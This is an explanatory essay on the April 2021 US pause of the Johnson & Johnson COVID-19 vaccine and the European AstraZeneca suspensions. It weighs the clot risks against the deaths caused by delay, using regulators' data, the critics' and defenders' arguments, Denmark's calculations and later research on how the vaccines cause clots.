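# The 2021 Johnson &amp; Johnson vaccine pause as a case of precautionary overreaction

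## What regulators knew and did in March and April 2021

On 13 April 2021, US federal health agencies recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine after six women developed a rare and dangerous combination of blood clots and low platelet counts within two weeks of the injection. The pause lasted until 23 April. A month earlier, most EU states had stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine, which works in much the same way, over similar cases. Critics immediately objected that such halts would cause more deaths than they prevented, and the pause has since become an example in arguments about how cautious regulators should be.

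Both vaccines carry the gene for a coronavirus protein into the body's cells using an adenovirus, a common type of virus, which the makers have altered so that it cannot reproduce. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which official documents call Janssen after the subsidiary that makes it, needs one dose and can be stored in a refrigerator. AstraZeneca's needs two doses and was not authorised in the United States. The United States also had large supplies of the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines, which use messenger RNA (mRNA) instead of an adenovirus, while many European countries were struggling to get enough of any vaccine.

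In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine may be used, and it authorised Johnson & Johnson's for emergency use on 27 February. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends who should get it, on the advice of a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). In Europe, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates vaccines for the whole EU, and its safety committee, the PRAC, investigates suspected side effects. Member states then design their own vaccination campaigns based on the EMA's evaluation, according to its notice of 31 March 2021, *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine*. A government could therefore stop giving a vaccine that the EMA still supported, as many did in March.

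Cerebral venous sinus thrombosis (CVST), the type of clot that raised the alarm, blocks the large veins that drain blood from the brain. It usually begins with a headache and can progress to seizures, weakness in a limb or coma. Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS) is the broader diagnosis. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, define it as an acute clot in a vein or artery together with a newly low platelet count, in a patient with no recent known exposure to the anticoagulant heparin. The combination is odd because platelets help blood to clot, so a shortage of them would ordinarily make bleeding more likely.

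On 23 April, Michael Streiff, a haematologist at Johns Hopkins, gave ACIP the leading explanation for the clots, according to the CDC's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) Summary Report* (2021) for that day. Antibodies attach to platelet factor 4 (PF4), a protein that platelets release. The resulting complexes activate more platelets, which form clots, so fewer platelets are left in circulation. Doctors already knew this pattern as a rare reaction to heparin, the usual treatment for clots. The vaccinated patients had the antibodies even though they had not received heparin, and giving it to them could make their condition worse.

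### The European suspensions

Austria took the first national measure on 7 March, when it stopped using only a single batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine, according to the chronology in the European Medicines Agency's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021). Denmark paused its whole AstraZeneca programme on 11 March, pending an investigation of clot reports that included one death, and other countries followed within days. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) counts 17 EU states that had suspended the vaccine by 16 March, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain.

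Denmark had little evidence of a problem when it suspended the vaccine on 11 March. An analysis of 8 March had found no increase in clots overall, and the 269 reports in the EMA's database by 11 March came mostly from the UK, from patients with a median age of 70. On 13 March Norway alerted other regulators to three people aged 30 to 49 who had developed CVST and low platelets within ten days of vaccination. On 15 March the Paul Ehrlich Institute, Germany's vaccine regulator, described six women aged 20 to 49 with CVST, two of whom had died, and judged that chance would not have produced so many. Germany suspended the vaccine that day, for a more specific reason than Denmark had had. The EMA then shifted its inquiry from clots in general to these unusual ones.

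The EMA and the British regulator both held throughout that the AstraZeneca vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. On 16 March, the British regulator knew of 4 possible cases of CVST with low platelets after 11 million doses, while Germany was seeing about 4 cases per million doses. Age may explain part of that gap, since EU states had given the vaccine mainly to adults under 60.

The PRAC reported on 18 March. The European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) lists 18 cases of CVST and 7 of disseminated intravascular coagulation (DIC), in which clots form in many vessels at once, among about 20 million vaccinated people in the UK and the European Economic Area. Nine of these patients had died. The committee said that a causal link is "not proven, but is possible", and it wanted doctors and patients warned. It did not recommend that anyone stop using the vaccine.

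### Observed and expected cases

The EMA uses "safety signal" to mean information about a new or incompletely documented adverse event that a medicine may have caused and that warrants investigation. Case reports alone seldom show whether a vaccine caused an illness, because some people will fall ill after vaccination by coincidence. Investigators therefore estimate how many cases the same people would have had over the same period without the vaccine (the background rate) and compare that estimate with the number observed.

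By 16 March, the EMA had reports of 12 cases of CVST in people under 50 within 14 days of the injection, compared with 1.35 expected. It had reports of 5 cases of DIC, compared with fewer than 1 expected. It saw no such imbalance in older people.

If cases occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k cases is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, where λ is the expected number. With λ at 1.35, the probability of 12 or more cases is about 2 in 100 million. Coincidence can therefore practically be ruled out, provided that 1.35 is about right.

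The true background rate may have been higher than the EMA's figure. The EMA's assessment report cites the usual estimate of 2 to 5 cases of CVST per million adults a year, but also two newer studies, from the Netherlands and southern Australia, that found 13.2 and 15.7. The condition is also more common in young women, whom some national campaigns had reached in greater numbers. The baseline also came from before the pandemic, and COVID-19 itself causes clots. If the true background rate was three times the EMA's figure, the expected number of cases (λ) would be 4.05, and the chance of 12 or more would rise to about 1 in 1,000. Chance begins to look like an ordinary explanation only at around six times the EMA's figure, when it would produce such a cluster about one time in eight.

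Publicity also prompts doctors to report cases they might otherwise have left out. The EMA singled out CVST in people under 50 after seeing where the cases lay, and choosing a group that way makes any cluster look more surprising than it is. Under-reporting, on the other hand, makes the signal look weaker than it is. Only several large errors in the same direction would eliminate the signal, but the uncertainty explains why the EMA stopped short of calling the link proven.

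The same EMA statement put the total number of clots below the number expected in the general population, which is consistent with an excess of one rare type. Ordinary clots in the legs and lungs affect about 1 person in 1,000 each year, by Streiff's figure, so 20 million people would have about 770 in any fortnight. The EMA had received 469 reports of clots of every kind. A dozen extra cases of a very rare type would barely change a total of that size, and spontaneous reports miss many common clots anyway. The reassuring total was accurate, but it had little bearing on the question Norway and Germany had raised.

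### Resumption and the April finding

Most of the countries that had suspended the vaccine, including Germany, France and Italy, resumed using it within days of the EMA's review, but Denmark kept its suspension and later dropped the vaccine. Case reports kept rising, and by 4 April the EMA's database held 169 reports of CVST and 53 of clots in the abdominal veins, among some 34 million vaccinated people (Oliver, 2021, *Risk/Benefit assessment of thrombotic thrombocytopenic events after Janssen COVID-19 vaccines*, CDC presentation). In its second recommendation, adopted on 7 April, the PRAC now found a causal link plausible and had unusual clots with low platelets listed as a very rare side effect, but it still judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

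The British figures suggest how incomplete the early counts were. Possible cases rose from 4 in mid-March to 77 by 14 April, although the number of doses did not quite double. Many governments responded by setting age limits instead of halting the vaccine's use. The UK restricted it to people aged 30 and over on 7 April, and other European countries set minimum ages between 55 and 70, as the CDC's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) Summary Report* (2021) for 14 April notes.

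### The US pause, 12 to 23 April

Because of the European reports, CDC staff were checking clot cases in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the national early-warning database, in near real time. Between 19 March and 12 April they found six cases of CVST with low platelets after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. ACIP's vaccine safety subgroup reviewed them on Monday 12 April. Its members worried most that doctors would recognise the condition too late, and they wanted doctors told promptly.

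The next morning, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reported six cases among more than 6.8 million doses, all in women aged 18 to 48 whose symptoms had begun 6 to 13 days after vaccination. It recommended a pause "out of an abundance of caution" until ACIP had met and the FDA had reviewed its analysis. The pause was also meant to give doctors time to learn how to recognise and treat these patients, for whom heparin might be dangerous. Peter Marks, the FDA's vaccine chief, told reporters that day that Americans do not "have a lot of tolerance for friendly fire" when it comes to side effects (Neergaard and Stobbe, 2021, *U.S. officials say they need more time to weigh J&J vaccine risks*).

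Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*, told ACIP on 14 April that four of the six women had already received heparin, the treatment that had raised concern. One woman had died and three were still in hospital. All five women tested had antibodies to PF4.

His comparison with the background rate was simpler than the EMA's. Women aged 20 to 50 had received about 1.4 million doses, and he assumed that each had been at risk for half of the 41 days since the rollout began. At a background rate of 0.5 to 2 cases per 100,000 a year, 0.39 to 1.58 cases would be expected, and six were observed. A Poisson calculation puts the chance of six or more cases at roughly 4 in a million for the lowest rate and 6 in 1,000 for the highest. Nirav Shah, the head of Maine's public health agency, objected to leaving men out of the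 denominator. He pointed out that men had developed the condition in Europe and one had in Johnson & Johnson's own trial, and that counting male recipients would lower the ratio a good deal.

That was a fair point, but the comparison was also biased in the opposite direction, because it used the rate of all CVST, with or without low platelets. The CDC could not yet estimate the rate of CVST with low platelets. On 23 April Oliver put it at 0.7 to 1.6 cases per million people a year. At that rate, fewer than one case would have been expected among everyone given the Johnson & Johnson vaccine by 12 April, regardless of sex or age. The committee also had evidence that the six cases closely resembled the European ones, which the EMA had linked to a similar vaccine a week before, and that no cases of the syndrome had been reported after some 182 million doses of the mRNA vaccines.

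ACIP nevertheless ended its 14 April meeting without a vote, which left the pause in force. An FDA representative, Dr Fink, described how vaccinations could resume quickly, with warnings added to the fact sheets given to recipients beforehand. Several members preferred to wait. Beth Bell, who chaired the committee's COVID-19 vaccine work group, said they had had less than two days to consider the problem and did not know how large the risk was or who faced it. Keipp Talbot argued that the country could be more cautious because it had the mRNA vaccines, and Sarah Long wanted at least another month. Shimabukuro pointed out that many recipients were still within the one to two weeks in which symptoms appear. Outside the committee, Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins had already warned of "a litany of cancellations" in Healio's *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine* (2021).

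On 20 April the PRAC reviewed eight US cases, asked for a warning on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine as well, and again found that the benefits outweighed the risks. ACIP met for the second time on 23 April. By then, 15 cases of TTS had been confirmed after 7.98 million doses, all in women, 12 of whom had CVST. *Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS) following Janssen COVID-19 vaccine* (Shimabukuro, 2021) reported three deaths, seven patients still in hospital and five at home. The rate was 7.0 cases per million doses in women aged 18 to 49, with a peak of 11.8 among those in their thirties, and 0.9 per million in older women. Six patients, all in hospital before the 13 April alert to doctors, had received heparin. None of the three who died had received it, so the wrong treatment cannot explain their deaths.

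CDC analysts then set these risks against the benefits of vaccination. MacNeil and colleagues published the results per million doses, over one month at the infection rates of the time:

| Group | Hospital admissions prevented | Intensive care admissions prevented | Deaths prevented | TTS cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 297 | 56 | 6 | 7 |
| Women 50 and over | 2,454 | 661 | 394 | 1 |
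| Men 18–49 | 272 | 51 | 6 | 1 |
| Men 50 and over | 2,821 | 760 | 471 | 0 |

The benefits clearly outweigh the risks for people over 50, but the balance is much closer for younger women. If one in five TTS patients dies, as three of the first 15 had, seven cases would mean one or two deaths, compared with six deaths prevented. The analysis compared the vaccine with no vaccine, which overstates its benefit for women who could have had an mRNA dose instead. It also counted only a month of protection, which understates the benefit. The committee did not see these exact numbers, because the figures shown at the meeting were per two million doses, according to a note in CDC's *ACIP Presentation Slides* (2021). The error did not change the ratio of benefit to risk.

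A second model covered the whole population for six months and included the protection that vaccinated people give to others. Resuming vaccination for all adults at half the earlier pace would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths, depending on how fast the virus spread, and cause 26 cases of TTS. Resuming only for people 50 and over would prevent 54 to 257 deaths and cause two cases. On these estimates, an age limit would have avoided 24 cases of TTS but led to at least 500 more deaths.

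ACIP members could recommend against the vaccine, restore it for all adults with an FDA warning, restrict it to people aged 50 and over, or restore it with explicit advice that women under 50 might choose another product. State and local health departments had told the CDC that they relied on the single dose for homeless, homebound and imprisoned people, who are hard to reach for a second dose, and that sites would struggle to stock two vaccines. The committee voted 10 to 4, with one member recused, to reaffirm its recommendation for everyone aged 18 and over. The FDA added a warning about rare clots, chiefly in women aged 18 to 49, and the pause ended that day. The four who voted no wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

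## The critics' argument and the replies in spring 2021

Critics objected to the pause before ACIP met. On 13 April Nate Silver, editor-in-chief of the statistics site FiveThirtyEight, tweeted that halting a vaccine over six cases in seven million people was "going to get people killed" and would put others off vaccination. He added that officials "keep making mistakes by orders of magnitude". Mediaite's *Nate Silver Feuds With CNN Medical Analyst on Twitter* (2021) collects the tweets. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogged a weekly review of COVID-19 data, had attacked the European suspensions in similar terms four weeks earlier.

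The critics argue that a pause prevents few injuries because the clots are so rare. They say it causes more deaths than it prevents, because some people catch COVID-19 while they wait and others lose confidence and never get vaccinated. In their view, officials order a pause anyway because the public will blame them for a clot but not for a COVID-19 death that an earlier injection would have prevented. The critics could be right about the deaths even if they are wrong about officials' motives.

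### Mowshowitz's two posts

On 18 March Mowshowitz wrote that the AstraZeneca vaccine "does not cause blood clots". He attributed the suspensions to "pure p-hacking", which means trying one comparison after another until something looks statistically significant by luck. When a reader challenged this, he replied that regulators had searched every condition, region and time lag for something above its usual rate, without allowing for the number of comparisons they had made. He also thought it unfair to compare recipients with the general population because the vaccine was given mainly to the elderly, although most EU states were giving it to younger adults.

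The EMA's comparison of observed and expected cases, published just after his post, answers most of the p-hacking charge. The American cases weaken the charge further, because a pattern found by luck in one dataset should not reappear on another continent with a second vaccine of the same type.

He also argued that even if the vaccine had caused every reported clot and every patient had died, it would still be worth taking for the recipient's own health "by multiple orders of magnitude". His figures were 39 cases in 9.7 million doses, which would be about 4 deaths per million. He was right by a wide margin for people over 50, for whom the CDC later estimated that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine prevented about 400 deaths per million doses in a month. For younger women the estimate was 6, hardly more than his 4.

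By 15 April, two days into the US pause, he accepted that the rare disorder might be real but said he did not care, because the numbers were too small to matter. He thought the FDA should have listed it as an extremely rare side effect. In the best case he could find for the other side, officials might believe that conspicuous caution raises confidence, that a pause would improve treatment of these clots, and that nobody should assume the problem was small before checking. He said this might justify stopping for a day and calling a meeting.

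Mowshowitz found it hardest to excuse ACIP for meeting and then leaving the pause in force, without even confining it to young women. With a narrower halt, clinics could have kept up their pace by giving the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to everyone else and saving other vaccines for young women. Silver had proposed a similar restriction, a halt for women aged 16 to 49. Mowshowitz conceded that the vaccine was a small part of the American campaign and that the pause would not kill hundreds of thousands of people, at least in the United States, but he wrote, "If we're lucky, it will only kill thousands."

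### Blame and the invisible graveyard

The claim about motives is older than the pandemic. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an undated essay by critics of the agency, distinguishes two errors a regulator can make: allowing a harmful drug (type 1) and withholding a beneficial one (type 2). If a new drug kills "little Tommy," reporters interview his parents and Congress holds hearings, but if he dies because he could not get a drug the FDA had not yet allowed, his parents may never learn that it existed. Bad approvals also tend to get corrected because injured patients complain, while patients who have never heard of a withheld drug do not.

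The essay quotes Henry Miller, a physician who led the FDA's review of recombinant human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because a fast approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The argument's best-known image comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015) that people who die because the FDA fails to approve a good drug are buried in "an invisible graveyard". In Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), he argued that overlooking these deaths biases decisions towards delay.

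Mowshowitz came to the subject through ethics. His 2019 essay on lopsided blame, *Asymmetric Justice*, starts from *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015). *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* describes a common habit of blaming anyone who notices or touches a problem, even if they leave it slightly better than they found it. An official who is judged this way is safest allowing as little as possible.

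He saw that the idea could also be used to argue against his anger at Europe. The United States had never authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine and was keeping tens of millions of doses in warehouses, while the Europeans had at least begun to use it. He answered that stopping a vaccine already in use does active harm beyond the missing doses.

Psychologists have tested a related tendency, omission bias, in which people judge harm from acting more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) describe their 1990 experiment, in which subjects imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would remove that risk but might kill some children, and subjects gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept anything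 below 10. Most answered well below 9, the reluctant ones averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk at all. The bias shrank sharply when subjects learned that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu without it.

Ritov and Baron report another result closely relevant to TTS in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012), a reprint of the 1990 paper. Subjects grew more reluctant to vaccinate when they heard that the deaths would fall within a "risk group", even though the overall risk was the same and no test for membership was available.

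Omission bias, a preference for inaction, could favour a halt even though stopping a national programme is itself an act, because a vaccination campaign continues only if people keep giving injections. In 1992 Ritov and Baron found that when keeping the status quo required action and giving it up did not, subjects preferred to give it up. Connolly and Reb dispute that omission bias explains parents' reluctance to vaccinate in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, and ask in the subtitle where the "omission" and the "bias" are.

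None of this proves that officials halted the vaccine to avoid blame. An official Q&A page in Germany cited possible legal consequences, which Mowshowitz treated as an admission. In the United States, one insider told the *Washington Post* that officials saw "a tremendous need for trust in the vaccine", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Concern for trust and fear of blame would often lead to the same decision. But the vote of 23 April fits the blame theory poorly. Officials who feared only visible harm would have chosen an age limit, which would have prevented nearly all the further clots that the CDC expected.

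### The direct cost of the delay

The number of deaths caused by the delay alone can be estimated from a few assumptions. Clinics had given 6.8 million doses in 41 days, about 166,000 a day, so a halt of 11 days (counting both 13 and 23 April) held back roughly 2 million. Mowshowitz's tables show 4,873 US deaths from COVID-19 in the week to 14 April, or about 700 a day. If these fell among the roughly 200 million people who had not been vaccinated, each of them ran a daily risk of 3.5 in a million. Suppose that the vaccine prevents 80% of deaths and that each dose arrived 11 days late:

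2,000,000 × 11 × 0.0000035 × 0.8 ≈ 62 deaths

At the rate of TTS known by 23 April, 2 million doses would cause about four cases and, if one patient in five dies, about one death. Even these figures overstate the pause's benefit, because people who took the same vaccine after the pause ran the same risk a little later.

The average conceals large differences in age. The CDC's estimates of deaths prevented in a month, scaled down to 11 days, give a better idea of who bore the cost:

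| Who waits | COVID-19 deaths caused by the delay | Clot deaths avoided at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million average unvaccinated people, 11 days | about 60 | about 1 |
| 2 million adults, half of them 50 or over, 11 days | about 160 | about 1 |
| 1 million people aged 50 and over, 11 days | about 160 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 million women aged 18–49, 11 days | about 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 million women aged 18–49 who get an mRNA dose 3 days later | fewer than 1 | 1 to 2 |

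These figures omit the onward infections that vaccination would have prevented, which would raise the estimated deaths from the halt. They also omit any quick catch-up in vaccinations afterwards, which would lower that estimate. Neither is likely to reverse the result for older people. For young women the two risks are about equal, and a quick switch to an mRNA vaccine makes the halt worthwhile. The critics were right that a halt for all adults led to more deaths than it directly prevented, and their proposal to limit it to young women was better on these numbers.

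At the average risk used above, 2,000 deaths would require about 4 million people to stay unvaccinated for six months because of the pause, with the virus killing at April's rate throughout. Fewer people would be enough if most of them were old. Mowshowitz's forecast of thousands of deaths therefore depended almost entirely on how much the pause reduced confidence in vaccines, which nobody could yet have measured well.

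### The defenders' replies

The strongest medical reason for acting fast was the risk that doctors who had never heard of TTS would keep treating it with heparin. The patients known to have received heparin were all in hospital before the alert went out. That is some evidence that the warning worked, but officials could have issued it without pausing vaccination, as the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman argued in a column he finished on the day the pause ended. He thought an announcement alone could have reached doctors and recent recipients, though he acknowledged that stopping the vaccine made bigger news. He was also willing to concede that a pause of a day or two might have done more medical good than harm.

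Defenders also feared that the six known cases were the first of many. In Britain the reported rate per dose had risen about tenfold in a month. If the American rate had been ten times what the CDC knew on 23 April, two million doses would have caused about eight clot deaths, still far fewer than 60. But a million doses given to women under 50 would have caused about 14 clot deaths, compared with about 2 deaths from the delay. Uncertainty about the true rate was therefore a good argument for stopping injections in young women but a weak one for men of 70.

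ACIP members replied that they did not yet know who was at risk, and a few men had developed the syndrome. But a temporary restriction can rest on a good guess, and all six American cases suggested the same risk group. The members also argued that the country could wait because it had other vaccines. That is true of someone who could get an mRNA appointment the same week without delaying another person's dose. Mowshowitz saw signs that some places were beginning to run out of willing recipients, so switching vaccines there would cause little delay. Switching was always harder for the homeless and homebound people for whom health departments had reserved the single-dose vaccine.

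Pausing a vaccine can also be defended on ethical grounds, without counting deaths. The Danish Health Authority, in *Vedr. fortsat udrulning af COVID-19 vaccine i Danmark uden Vaxzevria* (2021), pointed out that vaccination differs from ordinary treatment. A doctor prescribes a drug to a sick patient after weighing that patient's risks and discussing alternatives. In a mass campaign, the state chooses the vaccine and urges healthy people to take it, including many who are in little danger themselves. Recipients have to rely on the authorities' judgement. The state therefore owes each of them an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, even when the total for the population is favourable. This is a serious argument for protecting young women, or at least for telling them about the risk, but it gives no reason to deny the vaccine to a 65-year-old who would benefit from it.

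Most of the public debate was about trust. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist in the affected age group, wrote that the announcement showed the safety system working as intended and that recipients could feel reassured. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More on the Pause* (2021), agreed that the risk was far below that of COVID-19 but thought that people's intuitive sense of danger mattered as much as the statistics when officials were trying to build trust. Céline Gounder, an infectious disease physician, told Silver that he was no expert on the psychology of vaccine confidence and asked how his approach would win back people who already distrusted the government. Silver's proposal was weak on this point, because he wanted the FDA to "quietly investigate" after halting the vaccine for women aged 16 to 49, and no agency could keep such a halt quiet.

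In his best answer, Silver wrote that if California's governor closed every beach while insisting that shark attacks were extremely rare, people would not be keener to swim once the beaches reopened. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci took a narrower position in tweets reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Tufekci, Gertz, and Silver on the FDA's Pause on the J&J Vaccine* (2021). She favoured an abundance of caution against tail risk, meaning a small chance of an extremely large loss, and wanted a full investigation of rare events. But she denied that "caution" was the word for "dramatic, forward-leaning and irreversible acts". People would remember the pause even though officials could restart injections in a day. She said the investigation reassured her, but given how news travels, she doubted that everyone who "should" feel reassured would. Axios' *The new vaccine threat is fear itself* (2021) offered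 some support for that doubt. Among the 20 stories about the pause with the most engagement on social media, only two had headlines that mentioned how rare the clots were.

Sandman compared secrecy, a pause and informed consent. He argued that secrecy works only until people discover it, and that those who learn officials hid a danger tend to overestimate it and stop trusting the officials. He credited the authorities with avoiding secrecy. A pause is honest but sends a mixed message, because officials stop a vaccine as too risky while telling people they would be foolish to worry about it. He preferred informed consent, which meant announcing the clots, continuing to vaccinate and giving people the facts to decide for themselves. Officials would have told young women that it made sense to choose another vaccine or to wait a week or two. Ideally, they would have warned everyone before the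 first injection that rare side effects might emerge.

Sandman's proposal answers Gounder's objection because it hides nothing, and it also delivers the warning about heparin. But the evidence for it is weak. Sandman acknowledged that there was little research on how the public interprets official over-caution, and he relied largely on his experience as a consultant. He also criticized his own side's statistics. Officials who called the risk less than one in a million had counted older men and people vaccinated too recently to show symptoms. He thought the proper denominator was about a million women, which makes the risk about six in a million.

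### Denmark's calculation

Denmark made the best numerical case for a halt, but only after it had already halted. When it stopped the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March, it cited the precautionary principle, which allows protective action before a cause is proven. Two weeks later, the Danish Health Authority admitted in *Sundhedsstyrelsens faglige overvejelser bag fortsat pausering af COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) that it had not calculated how many deaths the vaccine could have prevented in the meantime, but it judged that there would be few.

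By 13 April the authority had calculated the risk of death. Danish and Norwegian registries showed 2.5 cases of CVST per 100,000 vaccinated people under 65, or 1 in 40,000, which was more than twice the rate the EMA had reported for these clots. The authority assumed that 20 to 40% of patients would die, which comes to 5 to 10 deaths per million people vaccinated, compared with 4 in Mowshowitz's supposedly extreme case.

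The authority then estimated the benefit of 200,000 courses of the vaccine. Leaving the vaccine out would delay the national programme by about two weeks. At April's infection rates, 200,000 people aged 65 to 69 would have about 74 confirmed infections a week, leading to 12 hospital admissions, one of them to intensive care. A group of the same size aged 50 to 54 would have 158 infections, 13 admissions and at most one in intensive care. If a first dose prevented half of these, a two-week delay would lead to about one additional intensive care admission in the older group and fewer than one in the younger. Vaccinating either group would cause about five cases of CVST. Søren Brostrøm, the authority's director-general, expected one or two of those patients to die (Olsen 2021, *Why did Denmark ditch the AstraZeneca vaccine?*). The authority concluded that the vaccine's risks would still outweigh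 its benefits even if the epidemic became two or three times worse.

Comparing clots with intensive care admissions leaves out about a dozen hospital admissions in each group, as well as deaths outside intensive care. The authority's own tables allow a comparison of deaths. Of the 1,944 people aged 65 to 69 who had tested positive in 2021, 37 (1.9%) died within 30 days. Preventing 74 infections in that group would save about 1.4 lives, roughly equal to the one or two deaths the clots would cause. For people aged 50 to 54, the same method gives about 0.3 lives saved, so the case for dropping the vaccine is clear. The case is less clear for the older group, although the authority expected them to wait only one extra week, which halves the loss to 0.7 lives. In an epidemic two or three times worse, the two risks would be about even for the older group.

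Low demand also counted against the vaccine, because the authority expected many people to refuse it or wait for another one, which would slow the programme further. Its own pause had contributed to that reluctance, as it had acknowledged in March.

The Danish Health Authority still agreed with the EMA that the AstraZeneca vaccine's benefits generally outweighed its risks. In *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* (2021), Brostrøm said that he "would not hesitate to use the vaccine" in a violent third wave with hospitals under pressure. Denmark later dropped the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for similar reasons. In *The Danish COVID-19 vaccine rollout continues*, the authority accepted that people aged 20 to 39 would wait up to four weeks longer as a result.

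The same reasoning would not have supported the US pause for all adults. Denmark was recording 8 to 14 COVID-19 deaths a week in a population of 5.8 million, and the American death rate per head was roughly eight times as high. The clot rate known to the CDC on 23 April, 1.9 per million doses, was about a thirteenth of the one Denmark used, though the CDC's figure came from voluntary reports, which miss cases that registries record. An American halt therefore gave up much more protection against COVID-19 to avoid a smaller known risk, except among young women.

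## What later evidence showed about safety, uptake and trust

Research since April 2021 has confirmed that both vaccines can cause TTS and has largely explained how. Studies of whether the halts destroyed confidence in vaccination, as critics warned they would, have been less conclusive.

### How the vaccines cause clots

Two reports published on 9 April 2021, four days before the US pause, described the antibodies behind the syndrome. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination* (Greinacher, Thiele and colleagues, 2021) described 11 patients in Germany and Austria who fell ill 5 to 16 days after the AstraZeneca vaccine. Nine were women, and six of the 11 died. The researchers also tested 28 blood samples that contained antibodies to PF4, and all 28 activated platelets without heparin. *Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination* (Schultz, Sørvoll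 and colleagues, 2021) reported similar antibodies in five health workers with clots in Norway, out of about 130,000 people vaccinated, or about 1 in 26,000.

Antibodies to PF4 do not always cause clots. *High Prevalence of Anti-PF4 Antibodies Following ChAdOx1 nCov-19 (AZD1222) Vaccination* reports them in 29 of 43 recipients who had no clots, but the levels were low and the antibodies did not activate platelets. For several years nobody knew which part of the vaccine provoked the antibodies that do cause clots. Baker, Boyd and colleagues (2021), in *ChAdOx1 interacts with CAR and PF4 with implications for thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, suspected the altered adenovirus. Pang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Anionic Substances Binding to Platelet Factor 4 in Vaccine-Induced Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia*, listed five candidates, including proteins on the virus's surface, its DNA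 and the additive Tween 80.

In February 2026, Wang, Schönborn and colleagues, in *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT*, traced the reaction to protein VII, which adenoviruses carry inside their shell, attached to their DNA. On their account, an earlier, ordinary adenovirus infection leads the immune system to make antibodies against protein VII and keep some of the B cells that produce them. The vaccine contains the same protein, so it makes those cells multiply. As they multiply, small random mutations arise in their antibody genes, which normally helps the body select antibodies that bind better. Very rarely, a mutation replaces a positively charged building block of the antibody (lysine) with a negatively charged one (glutamic acid). PF4 has a strong positive charge, so the altered antibody binds tightly to it instead of to the virus, which sets off the clotting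 that Streiff had described to ACIP.

The mutation appears to matter only in people who inherited certain versions of one antibody gene. Of 100 patients, 99 had one of these versions, compared with 20 to 60% of the general population, depending on ethnicity. All 21 patients whose antibodies the team sequenced had the mutation. The team made two copies of one patient's antibody, one with the mutation and one with it reversed. The copy without the mutation bound PF4 much more weakly and protein VII more strongly. It caused clots in 3 of 12 mice, while the copy with the mutation caused them in 13 of 15.

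These experiments support the later steps better than the earlier ones. The mice, which carried human PF4, received the finished antibody rather than the vaccine, so the experiment did not reproduce the whole sequence. The body's early alarm response to adenovirus DNA may also contribute, according to *Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia (VITT)*, a 2026 review. A case from Austria supports the link to protein VII. *Human Adenovirus B3 Induced VITT* (Irsara, Benainouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-year-old boy who developed clots and the same mutated antibody about a week after catching a common adenovirus. The critical segment of that virus's protein VII is nearly identical to the one in the two vaccines. Vaccine designers might be able to alter this segment.

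Mowshowitz was therefore wrong to say in March 2021 that the AstraZeneca vaccine did not cause clots. But knowing the mechanism would not have helped regulators choose whom to protect, because about 60% of people of European descent have the gene versions and the mutation usually seems to arise only after injection. The mechanism also does not explain why younger women had the highest rates. A real side effect justified an investigation and a warning. Whether it also justified stopping injections, and for whom, depends on how large the risk was.

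### Cases, restriction and withdrawal

By 7 April 2022 US authorities had confirmed 60 cases of TTS, nine of them fatal, among more than 18.6 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, according to FactCheck.org's *The Facts on the Recommended J&J Vaccine ‘Pause’*. That is 3.2 cases per million doses, compared with the 1.9 known when the pause ended. Farizo, Nair and Marks (2022), in *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*, an FDA memorandum, break the rate down by age and sex:

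| Age | Cases per million doses, women | Cases per million doses, men |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 30–39 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| 40–49 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| 50–64 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 65 and over | 1.4 | 0 |

Twenty of the 60 patients had their injection after the pause. The other 40 were among the roughly 8 million people vaccinated before it, a rate of about 5 per million. The defenders were right that the early count was incomplete, but the final rate was less than three times the one known on 23 April, not ten times. At 5 per million, the 2 million doses that the pause held back would have caused about ten cases and one or two deaths, far fewer than the estimated 60 deaths from the delay.

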